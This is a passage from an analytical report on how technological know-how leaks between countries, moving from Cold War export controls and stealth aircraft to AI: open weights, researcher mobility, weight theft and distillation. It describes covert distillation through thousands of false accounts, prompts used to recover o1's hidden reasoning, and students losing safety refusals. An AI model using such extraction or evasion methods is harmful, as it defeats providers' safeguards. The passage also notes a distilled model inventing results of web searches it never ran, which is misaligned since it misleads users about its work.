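Tacit knowledge also becomes less tacit over time. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine to do it. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but does not stop it. This conclusion fits the evidence better than the stronger claims on either side.

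### Computers in the Cold War

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls against the Soviet bloc through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The committee met in Paris and had no founding treaty. It restricted sales of computers, among other things, and any member could veto an exception.

IBM began delivering its System/360 family of large computers in 1965. A few years later the Soviet government told its factories to copy the design, largely so that the copies could run existing System/360 software. The first copies went into production in 1972, about seven years after IBM's first deliveries. Soviet engineers copied IBM's programs with relatively little trouble, because tapes are easy to duplicate, but found it much harder to reproduce reliable disk drives and chips.

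Here again the controls explain only part of the lag. Soviet engineers had built their own fast computer, the BESM-6, by 1967, but their government then chose to imitate a foreign machine that was already several years old. Soviet factories also had little reason to care whether customers liked the product.

COCOM depended on every member enforcing the rules. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Gilli and Gilli point out that Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make such propellers. In the early 1980s, two companies from COCOM countries, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union suitable machines and controllers. Soviet submarines became quieter, though some of the improvement came before the machines arrived.

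By the late 1980s, factories in Taiwan and elsewhere were making personal computers in huge numbers, and it made little sense to require export licenses for machines that anyone could buy in a shop. COCOM's members sharply relaxed the computer rules in 1990 and dissolved the organization in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Jet engines and stealth aircraft

Early jet engines spread quickly. Britain sold the Soviet Union some Rolls-Royce Nene engines in 1946 and 1947, and by 1949 Soviet copies were powering the MiG-15 fighter. But only a handful of companies can make a modern engine for a front-line fighter, and China, which has tried for decades, was still buying such engines from Russia in the 2010s.

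Gilli and Gilli attribute the change to complexity. An imitator saves time and money only if it can obtain foreign know-how and already has the laboratories, factories and trained staff to use it. They argue that both conditions held a century ago. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, made every other battleship obsolete, but Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, their guns were about equally accurate.

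A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Tolerances have also tightened. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy or defector could pass on only a small fraction of what those engineers knew.

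China's attempt to match the American F-22 is their test case. By 2011 Chinese hackers had taken some fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth fighters. China had also got hold of the wreck of an F-117, an older stealth aircraft that Serbian forces shot down in 1999. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, with weaker engines and a shape that was easier to detect from the side and rear. Between 2010 and 2015 China spent about $22 billion on military jet engines, and one exploded in a ground test. The estimates that Gilli and Gilli quote put a J-20 at $100–120 million and an F-22 at $143 million, which makes the copy 16 to 30 per cent cheaper. (They give the saving as 14 to 20 per cent, but their own figures do not produce that.)

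Even the United States would find it hard to reproduce the F-22. Six years after production stopped, the Air Force looked into restarting it and found that doing so would cost about $10 billion.

The theory behind stealth aircraft was never secret. In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published his work on how edges scatter radio waves. The US Air Force had it translated, and an engineer at Lockheed used it in the 1970s to calculate how an aircraft's shape would look on radar. The F-117 entered service in 1983. The Soviet Union had still not fielded a stealth aircraft when it dissolved in 1991.

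In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley objects that Gilli and Gilli neglect the law and the arms trade, through which countries can buy weapons they cannot build. He argues that the United States would hardly need export controls if complexity alone protected its weapons, and he thinks those controls and intellectual property law help keep China behind.

The comparison with Germany also has a weakness, because some of the difference between three years and twenty may reflect where each country started rather than what it was copying. Germany in 1906 was new to building battleships, but it was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, and Krupp's armour plate was better than the British equivalent. China in the late 1990s was much poorer than the United States and had experience only with Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

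Events since 2019 somewhat support the critics. China now fits the J-20 with better engines of its own and has built more of them than the United States built F-22s. In December 2024 it flew prototypes of a newer generation. The National Interest's *China's New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* adds that China does not need aircraft as good as America's if it can coordinate them well with drones and other weapons. So the lead in stealth was long but limited to a few decades.

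### Encryption software

In the early 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market programs only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key, using about 120 borrowed computers for eight days. Americans could have a version with 128-bit keys, which nobody could break by trying every key.

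The know-how was already public, because American researchers had published the essential mathematics in the 1970s. When the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, it reached other countries over the internet almost at once. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters printed the program, posted the books to Europe and scanned them back in.

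The different treatment of books and disks soon reached the courts. The State Department let Philip Karn export a textbook of cryptography but not a disk with the same programs on it, and in 1996 a federal judge upheld the decision. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one in his case that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court held that the Constitution's guarantee of free speech protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but it did not strike down the controls. American courts thus accepted that code can be speech but did not settle how far the government may restrict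 its export.

Commercial pressure probably did more than the courts to end American limits on encryption exports. A 1999 survey at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and American companies complained that they were losing sales to them. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of most retail encryption with keys of any length. Later that year it chose a design by two Belgians as its new encryption standard.

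The controls still meant that for about five years most foreigners who used American browsers had weak encryption, even though anyone determined could get the strong kind. The policy slowed the adoption of strong encryption far more than the spread of knowledge about it. Because of the policy, many websites were still accepting the old export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit this against Americans too.

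Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key, between 1970 and 1974. GCHQ kept the discovery secret for more than twenty years, until 1997. Academics in the United States had found the same methods by 1977, so the secrecy delayed the rest of the world by only a few years.

### Where AI fits

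| Technology | Main controls | Lag | What narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered cotton spinning | Bans on emigration and machine exports | 19 years, Britain to the United States | A trained emigrant |
| Atomic bomb | Secrecy, control of uranium | 4 years, United States to Soviet Union | A huge industrial effort, with help from spies |
| Large computers | COCOM licences | About 7 years, United States to Soviet Union | Copying, then cheap personal computers |
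| Stealth fighters | Secrecy, export bans | 12 years, F-22 to J-20 | Two decades of development, with help from hackers |
| Strong encryption | Export licences | Almost none for the know-how | Publication and foreign products |

Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the lags measure different things. Still, controls lasted longer where production needed rare equipment and large, experienced teams, and failed sooner where people could write the knowledge down and many wanted it. Cotton spinning also required practice, but one man could take enough skill across the Atlantic to reproduce it.

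Much of AI resembles encryption, in that its methods are in published papers, its programs and weights are files, and demand is enormous. Training the most advanced models is more like building jet engines, because it takes scarce chips and people who have done it before. But AI teams are smaller than aerospace teams, so a few people who change employers can take a larger share of the know-how with them. DeepSeek's report on its 2025 reasoning model listed about 200 authors, compared with the F-35's 6,000 engineers.

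Even an imperfect copy of an AI model is useful. Gilli and Gilli, answering Farley in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), note that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A chatbot that makes more mistakes than the best one can still find millions of users. This may be why Scharre (2026) expects no repeat of the long American leads in stealth and precision weapons, and thinks that cheap drones and AI are already helping weaker opponents. Gilli and Gilli expected armies to find it hard to build AI into complex weapons, and that could also be true.

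A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can switch it off, a form of control with no good precedent among these cases. Nobody could recall PGP, for example, once people had downloaded it. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). This kind of control can cut off access to a model immediately, but it does not affect what foreign engineers already know.

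## How does AI know-how leave a country?

Know-how usually leaves a company before it leaves a country. In 1985 Mansfield published figures from 100 American firms on how long their plans and inventions stayed secret. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) describes the sample as random, drawn from firms in thirteen manufacturing industries that did a lot of research. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

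Mansfield attributed this to ordinary channels. Engineers changed jobs and met at conferences, suppliers and customers passed on what they had seen, and competitors studied patents and took products apart. Some firms made little effort to keep secrets because they expected to fail.

Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen used similar questions from a 2014 survey of small and medium-sized firms in Flanders, Belgium. Of 423 firms that did research, 65 per cent said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors. Only 82 could say how long this had taken. Their average was 15 months, about the same as in the 1980s despite the arrival of the internet. Firms that had suffered a leak were about 17 percentage points more likely to face imitation. But managers found the timing hard to estimate, and the average leaves out secrets that never leaked, so it probably understates how long secrets last.

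Fifteen months would be a long time in AI, where leading developers replace their best models several times a year. OpenAI's lead with o1 lasted about four months, until DeepSeek published its own method.

These surveys counted leaks to any rival, at home or abroad. Companies also take know-how abroad themselves. Mansfield reports that about 75 per cent of the technologies that American multinationals passed to subsidiaries in developed countries between 1969 and 1978 were less than five years old, up from 27 per cent in the 1960s. AI companies do something similar when they open foreign laboratories. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published the residual network, a design that made very deep neural networks practical to train, and developers around the world adopted it. Several founders of Chinese AI companies had worked or trained there.

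### Papers and code

Published research spreads faster than other technical knowledge. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to estimate how long ideas take to pass between American firms. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. The study predates modern AI. AI researchers now usually post papers online before peer review, so the lag is likely to be much shorter today.

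The leading American laboratories used to publish a good deal. OpenAI's May 2020 paper on its GPT-3 language model gave the model's size, design and mix of training data. The company's March 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld all of these, along with the hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to wait six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic. Both companies still publish research, including work on safety, but they no longer publish full details of how to build a leading model.

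Chinese laboratories have become more open about their work. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, in December 2024, described the network's design and how the company had trained it on about 2,000 chips. A month later the company explained how it had taught a version of that model to reason, and listed two approaches that had failed. It released the weights of both models but not the training data.

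American engineers can now read more about how leading Chinese laboratories train their models than Chinese engineers can about leading American ones. This benefits the United States as long as the Chinese companies keep publishing. But secrecy at American laboratories also prevents American universities and start-ups from building on the methods those laboratories develop.

Even a detailed paper leaves out much of what a team learns during training. In 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper appeared, Meta published OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3. Hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times over about two months of training. Meta also published the team's logbook of these problems and the attempts to fix them, which put some of the team's tacit knowledge into a form others could read.

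### Open weights, and whom withholding delays

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per weight, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, far too large for an ordinary computer. A company with enough servers could therefore have a model close to the best without hiring anyone who knew how to train one.

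Governments that consider stopping such releases usually hope to slow their rivals. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. In Commey's mathematical model, a laboratory has built something useful to both attackers and defenders, such as an AI that finds flaws in software. If the laboratory keeps it private, the volunteers who maintain free software have fewer ways to get something similar than a foreign intelligence agency, which might steal the weights, use distillation, buy access through intermediaries, wait for a foreign release or build its own.

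The model treats each group's wait for a substitute as random. If a group's chance of finding one runs at a constant rate λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that it is still waiting after t years is

e^(−λt).

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits for a substitute of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of secrecy, an adversary has a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. If the capability is equally useful to both, releasing it at the start would therefore improve the defenders' position a year later more than the adversaries'.

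That does not make release the better policy. Petty criminals who could never have found a substitute would get the full benefit of the weights, and nobody could recall the file afterwards. One compromise is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This gives them an exclusive head start only if they put protections in place before the public release and before adversaries find their own substitute. Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate, taking six months on average, and publication also comes after six months. Using Commey's figure for adversaries, the chance of a head start is about 52 per cent.

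Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey does not claim to. When Commey varied thirteen inputs, each of the model's four policies came out best in some cases, and how often each did so depended heavily on the ranges chosen. The assumption that the groups find substitutes independently is also doubtful, because a release like Kimi K3 reaches everyone at once.

Commey's model concerns security, but its central question also applies to national advantage. A foreign government with money and engineers can often get a capability another way, while a small manufacturer at home cannot. But the manufacturer can usually pay for a hosted service, so a ban on publishing weights would probably hurt it less than it hurts the defenders in the model.

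### Researchers who change employer or country

MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had studied and where they worked. In 2022, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. In 2019, 59 per cent had worked in the United States and 11 per cent in China, so by 2022 China was keeping or attracting a much larger share.

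Most of those who had settled in the United States seem to have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. Both counts rely on published papers, so they miss people at laboratories that have stopped publishing, and those people may know the most valuable secrets.

DeepSeek shows that a Chinese laboratory may now depend little on people trained abroad. Researchers at Stanford University's Hoover Institution examined the backgrounds of about 200 people who had co-written the company's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often for just a year. Stricter American visa rules could have affected only that quarter, and everyone on the team could read American papers.

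Inside the United States, California makes it unusually easy for engineers to take their skills to a competitor. Most large American AI laboratories are there, and since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which bar employees from working for a rival for some time after they leave. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found that computer workers in Silicon Valley changed employer about 40 per cent more often than the average for their national sample. Workers in other Californian computer clusters also moved often, which suggests that state law played a part. But Californians outside the computer industry did not, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

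Employers in California can also discourage departing staff from sharing what they know by building a reputation for suing over patents. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009) found that semiconductor firms with such a reputation lost less knowledge when inventors left for other employers, especially start-ups. The effect was about as large in California as elsewhere. AI laboratories may find this harder to do, since patents protect training methods poorly.

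Engineers can also pass on know-how without changing jobs. In the 1980s, engineers at American steel mills readily gave proprietary know-how to their counterparts at competing firms, as von Hippel (1988) describes in *The Sources of Innovation*. They expected favours in return, so each firm gained as well as lost. A government might not mind such exchanges between domestic companies, but they increase the number of people who know a secret, and a foreign laboratory could learn it by hiring any one of them.

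A single recruit brings less know-how than a whole team. Someone who prepared data, for example, may know little about keeping thousands of chips running together. But a recruit usually knows which ideas failed, and can save a new employer months of fruitless experiments.

### Theft

The prosecution of Linwei Ding is probably the best-documented case of theft of American AI know-how. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large models. Prosecutors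 said the company's documents showed a plan to copy and improve Google's computing platform.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant to help a foreign government or knew that the theft would do so. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. The judge had seen "no indication" that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

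On 1 September the judge sentenced the former Google engineer to a year in prison less one day (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. He must also pay Google nearly $190,000, and he is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, including five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

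It is unclear whether Google's know-how ever reached a working Chinese laboratory. The accused engineer's lawyer told the jury, referring to the files, that he "never used them, he never transferred them," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. Any Chinese engineers who got the files would have had a detailed account of how Google runs its chips, but not the chips or the Google staff who could explain what the documents left out.

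American companies also lose AI secrets to one another. Anthony Levandowski took files on self-driving cars from Google in 2015, shortly before he left to start a company that Uber then bought. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020, and President Trump pardoned him the following January. In both cases the courts acted years after the copying, and much of the material may have lost its value by then.

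The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from leading AI companies, about how to prevent theft of a model's weights. It considered weights easier to guard than a model's design. The weight files are so large that a company has a good chance of noticing if someone copies them, and most staff can use a model without being able to read its weights directly. The design is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more employees need to know it.

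RAND defined five levels of security for model weights. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 should withstand a capable state that has made the company a top target. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a specialist guessed that most leading laboratories were between levels 2 and 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. If that is right, most of them could not reliably keep out a determined government. The speaker stressed that no public figures exist, and laboratories may have improved since the talk.

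Lapses at Anthropic in 2026 give some support to this estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the company's restricted Claude Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. In March the company had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool. As far as is known, nobody took the weights in either incident, so the group could use the model only while its access lasted.

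RAND researchers have since looked at methods, which are harder to guard. Their report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identified 44 ways an adversary could obtain a laboratory's methods. The experts they consulted thought that targeting people, rather than computers, was highly feasible even for weak adversaries. Employees who talk too freely at a conference or a party are a major risk that software cannot prevent.

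Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a pace of improvement at which the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that pace, a thief who obtained a full year's improvements would gain as much as by nearly tripling a stock of chips.

### The news that something works

A rival can also learn just from knowing that somebody has succeeded. Suppose a laboratory sees five equally promising ways to improve its models, only one of which works, and each takes six months to test. Testing them one after another will take 18 months on average. If a competitor's announcement reveals which one works, the laboratory will need only six. If the announcement reveals only that one of the five works, the search will take just as long, but the news may persuade managers to keep funding it after two failures.

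When OpenAI announced o1, it said that it had improved the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose as the model spent longer thinking. OpenAI withheld the details, but competent laboratories now knew which kind of experiment to run.

Outsiders often cannot tell independent rediscovery from a leak. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to keep a lead, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But these figures do not show how Chinese engineers narrowed the gap. They might have read American papers, learned from American models' answers or solved the same problems themselves. Better security would have made a difference only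 if they had relied on stolen secrets.

A company could prevent rivals from learning from its results and products only by keeping both to itself. It would then have no customers, and its country would get little economic benefit from the invention.

### What closing each route costs

Commey's model also helps explain why closing one route may achieve little. If a rival has several independent ways to get a capability, their rates add up. For example, a foreign laboratory might have yearly rates of 0.35 for its own research, 0.30 for other countries' open-weight releases, 0.15 for hiring and 0.15 for theft. The total is 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of 12.6 months. If the leading country stopped all theft, the wait would rise to 15 months, and if it also stopped all hiring, to about 18.5 months. These rates are invented, but in general, closing slow routes adds only a few months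 while a rival has fast routes that the leader cannot close.

Preventing theft brings the most benefit for the burden it imposes, at least at first. Domestic users lose nothing when a laboratory keeps thieves out, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that the two lowest levels of protection for methods impose little burden. The third level adds formal classification of documents and programmes to detect disloyal staff. Beyond the third level, a laboratory would have to isolate its research projects from one another, work in shielded buildings and restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. Its researchers would probably discover less because they could not discuss their results with colleagues outside their team.

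A government can forbid its own companies from publishing weights, but it can't forbid foreign companies. An American ban would not have stopped the release of Kimi K3. It would mainly have taken American models away from developers who want to run a model on their own machines, and more of them would then have built on Chinese models.

Restrictions on people may be the most damaging. In 2018 the American government began the China Initiative, a campaign to prosecute economic espionage and scientists who had concealed ties to China. The first academic to stand trial under it was Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee. The jury failed to agree, and in 2021 a judge acquitted him of fraud, concluding that he had been caught in confusing rules and had not set out to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming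 Hu* (2021).

The campaign also frightened many scientists whom nobody had accused. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond, and most people who think about leaving never do. But nearly half of leading AI researchers took their first degree in China, so the United States could lose a good deal of talent even if only a small share of them left.

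The United States has made the mistake of driving away a foreign expert before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1950 officials accused him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. They also stopped him from leaving the country, partly because of what he knew. They let him go to China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile programme.

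## Can a model's abilities be copied from its answers?

An AI company that guards its staff, methods and weights perfectly still has to send answers to its customers. A rival can collect those answers and train another model on them. This process is called distillation, and developers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

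### How distillation works

The developer writes or collects questions about whatever the student should learn, such as repairing software. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do most of the checking by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running the code. In other subjects, a person or another model has to judge them. The developer then trains the student on the remaining questions and answers.

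A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the tokens the teacher wrote become more probable. If x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training tries to make this sum small:

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A token to which the student assigned a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the sum, but this falls to about 0.1 once training has raised the probability to 0.9. The calculation uses the teacher's text and the student's probabilities, so the developer does not need the teacher's weights.

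DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model suggests how much training effort a stronger model's answers can save. The company trained two copies of an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. One learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, and solved 47 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The other learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, and solved 73 per cent. DeepSeek owned R1, but the same method works with examples from someone else's model.

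A teacher model can also help train a student by grading answers rather than writing them for the student to imitate. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Five thousand answers from o1

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe one case in unusual detail in *O1 Replication Journey*. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1, their team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected solutions to competition mathematics problems from OpenAI's o1 series. They kept only problems with numerical answers, which are easy to check. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of these models' reasoning, so the researchers used further prompts to fill in missing steps.

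They then picked about 5,000 answers in which the model looked back over its work and corrected itself. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, translated these into Chinese, and the two languages together made 10,750 pairs of questions and answers. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion weights, on the pairs. A selection of its scores, in per cent, looks like this:

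| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions, first set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Open-ended questions, second set | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Questions that contain a false claim | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| Safety, weakest of three tests | 92.0 | 86.5 |

Although every training example was about mathematics, the student model got better at planning and at explaining a programming fault. The exact gains are uncertain because each open-ended test had only 50 questions, marked by three experts. The model seems to have learned to consider alternatives and check its work. It did not learn facts, since mathematics solutions contain few of them, and its answers sometimes included made-up results from web searches it had not run.

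The average safety score across the three tests fell slightly, from 94.3 to 93.0. American companies worry about a larger version of this problem, in which a student model learns a dangerous skill from a teacher model's answers without also learning to refuse harmful requests as the teacher was trained to do.

The team also trained a separate student for mathematics. It solved 13 of 30 competition problems, one more than o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI sold. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) notes that this does not show a student overtaking its teacher, because the teacher was o1-mini, another model in the series, which solved 21.

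Huang and colleagues argue that a distilled model can never surpass its teacher. That is roughly right for a student that only imitates one teacher, but a developer can combine several teachers, discard their mistakes and continue with reinforcement learning. The more lasting limit is that a laboratory can distil a good model without learning how to make the next one, because the teacher's answers do not contain its design, its mix of data or the record of failed experiments. Huang and colleagues feared that young researchers who relied on distillation would never learn to develop their own methods.

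Price was hardly an obstacle. At the time, OpenAI charged $12 per million tokens of o1-mini's output, and the model used about 10,000 tokens on a hard competition problem, so even 50,000 such answers would have cost about $6,000.

### How much distillation goes on

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Training models on the answers of US models had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Alibaba researchers, for example, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The food-delivery company Meituan worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University to train a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents. A former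 Alibaba engineer said the method was attractive because a team could pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it.

The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, but the documents contain no instruction to use American models as teachers. Researchers described much of this work in published papers, so the review is good evidence that distillation is common. It is weaker evidence about how Chinese companies train their best models.

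American companies say that their models' answers have been collected covertly. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says Chinese laboratories get access through resellers that run thousands of false accounts. In February 2026 it attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a letter to two senators in June, it attributed another 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange group Euronext.

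The Alibaba campaign lasted from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily make. A company therefore has little chance of spotting such a campaign by checking accounts one at a time, and has to look for similar requests across many accounts.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, warns that the counts come from Anthropic alone and that nobody outside the company has verified them. The counts are also a poor measure of how much a copier gains. The Shanghai team changed a model's behaviour with 5,000 answers, and some of the millions of exchanges may have been routine programming help.

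In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says it cut the time and money needed to train a leading model.

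Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 and V3 came out. DeepSeek also released later versions of R1 and V3, so the agencies may have treated several versions as one.

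The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July. Training a model of K3's size takes months, so Moonshot probably used Fable's answers only in the last stage of training.

### The argument over cause

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had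 no basis in fact or law, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

The Chinese officials are right that the technique is standard, but this does not answer the complaint about false accounts or settle how much Chinese developers gained. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks Washington overrates distillation. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and credits Moonshot itself for its work on large groups of cooperating agents. He thinks ending the covert campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

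Everyone quoted in this argument has a stake in it. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports, and it argues that Chinese successes built on distillation do not prove that those limits have failed. Chinese developers want credit for their engineering. Test scores do not show how a model gained its abilities. A fair experiment would be to train the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without, but no laboratory has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

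The student in the Shanghai experiment was already a capable model, which Alibaba had trained on an enormous amount of text. Distillation then improved how it used what it knew. This last stage of training matters a great deal for reasoning and programming, the abilities that buyers and testers notice most. Distillation could therefore account for a good part of the narrowing in those areas, but the published evidence does not establish that it is the main cause.

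### Contracts, safeguards and bills

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms are similar. The Shanghai researchers wrote that, because of OpenAI's terms, their work was strictly for research and they would not disclose all of it. A Chinese company that buys answers under a false name faces less legal risk. OpenAI would have to prove the company's identity and then persuade a Chinese court to enforce an American contract, so the usual penalty is a closed account.

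Other laws offer uncertain protection. American copyright probably doesn't cover most of a model's answers, because it requires a human author. Trade-secret law might protect reasoning that a company deliberately hides, but is unlikely to protect answers it has sold. American companies would also be in an awkward position if they sued. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that writers, artists and media organisations are suing these companies for training on other people's work without permission.

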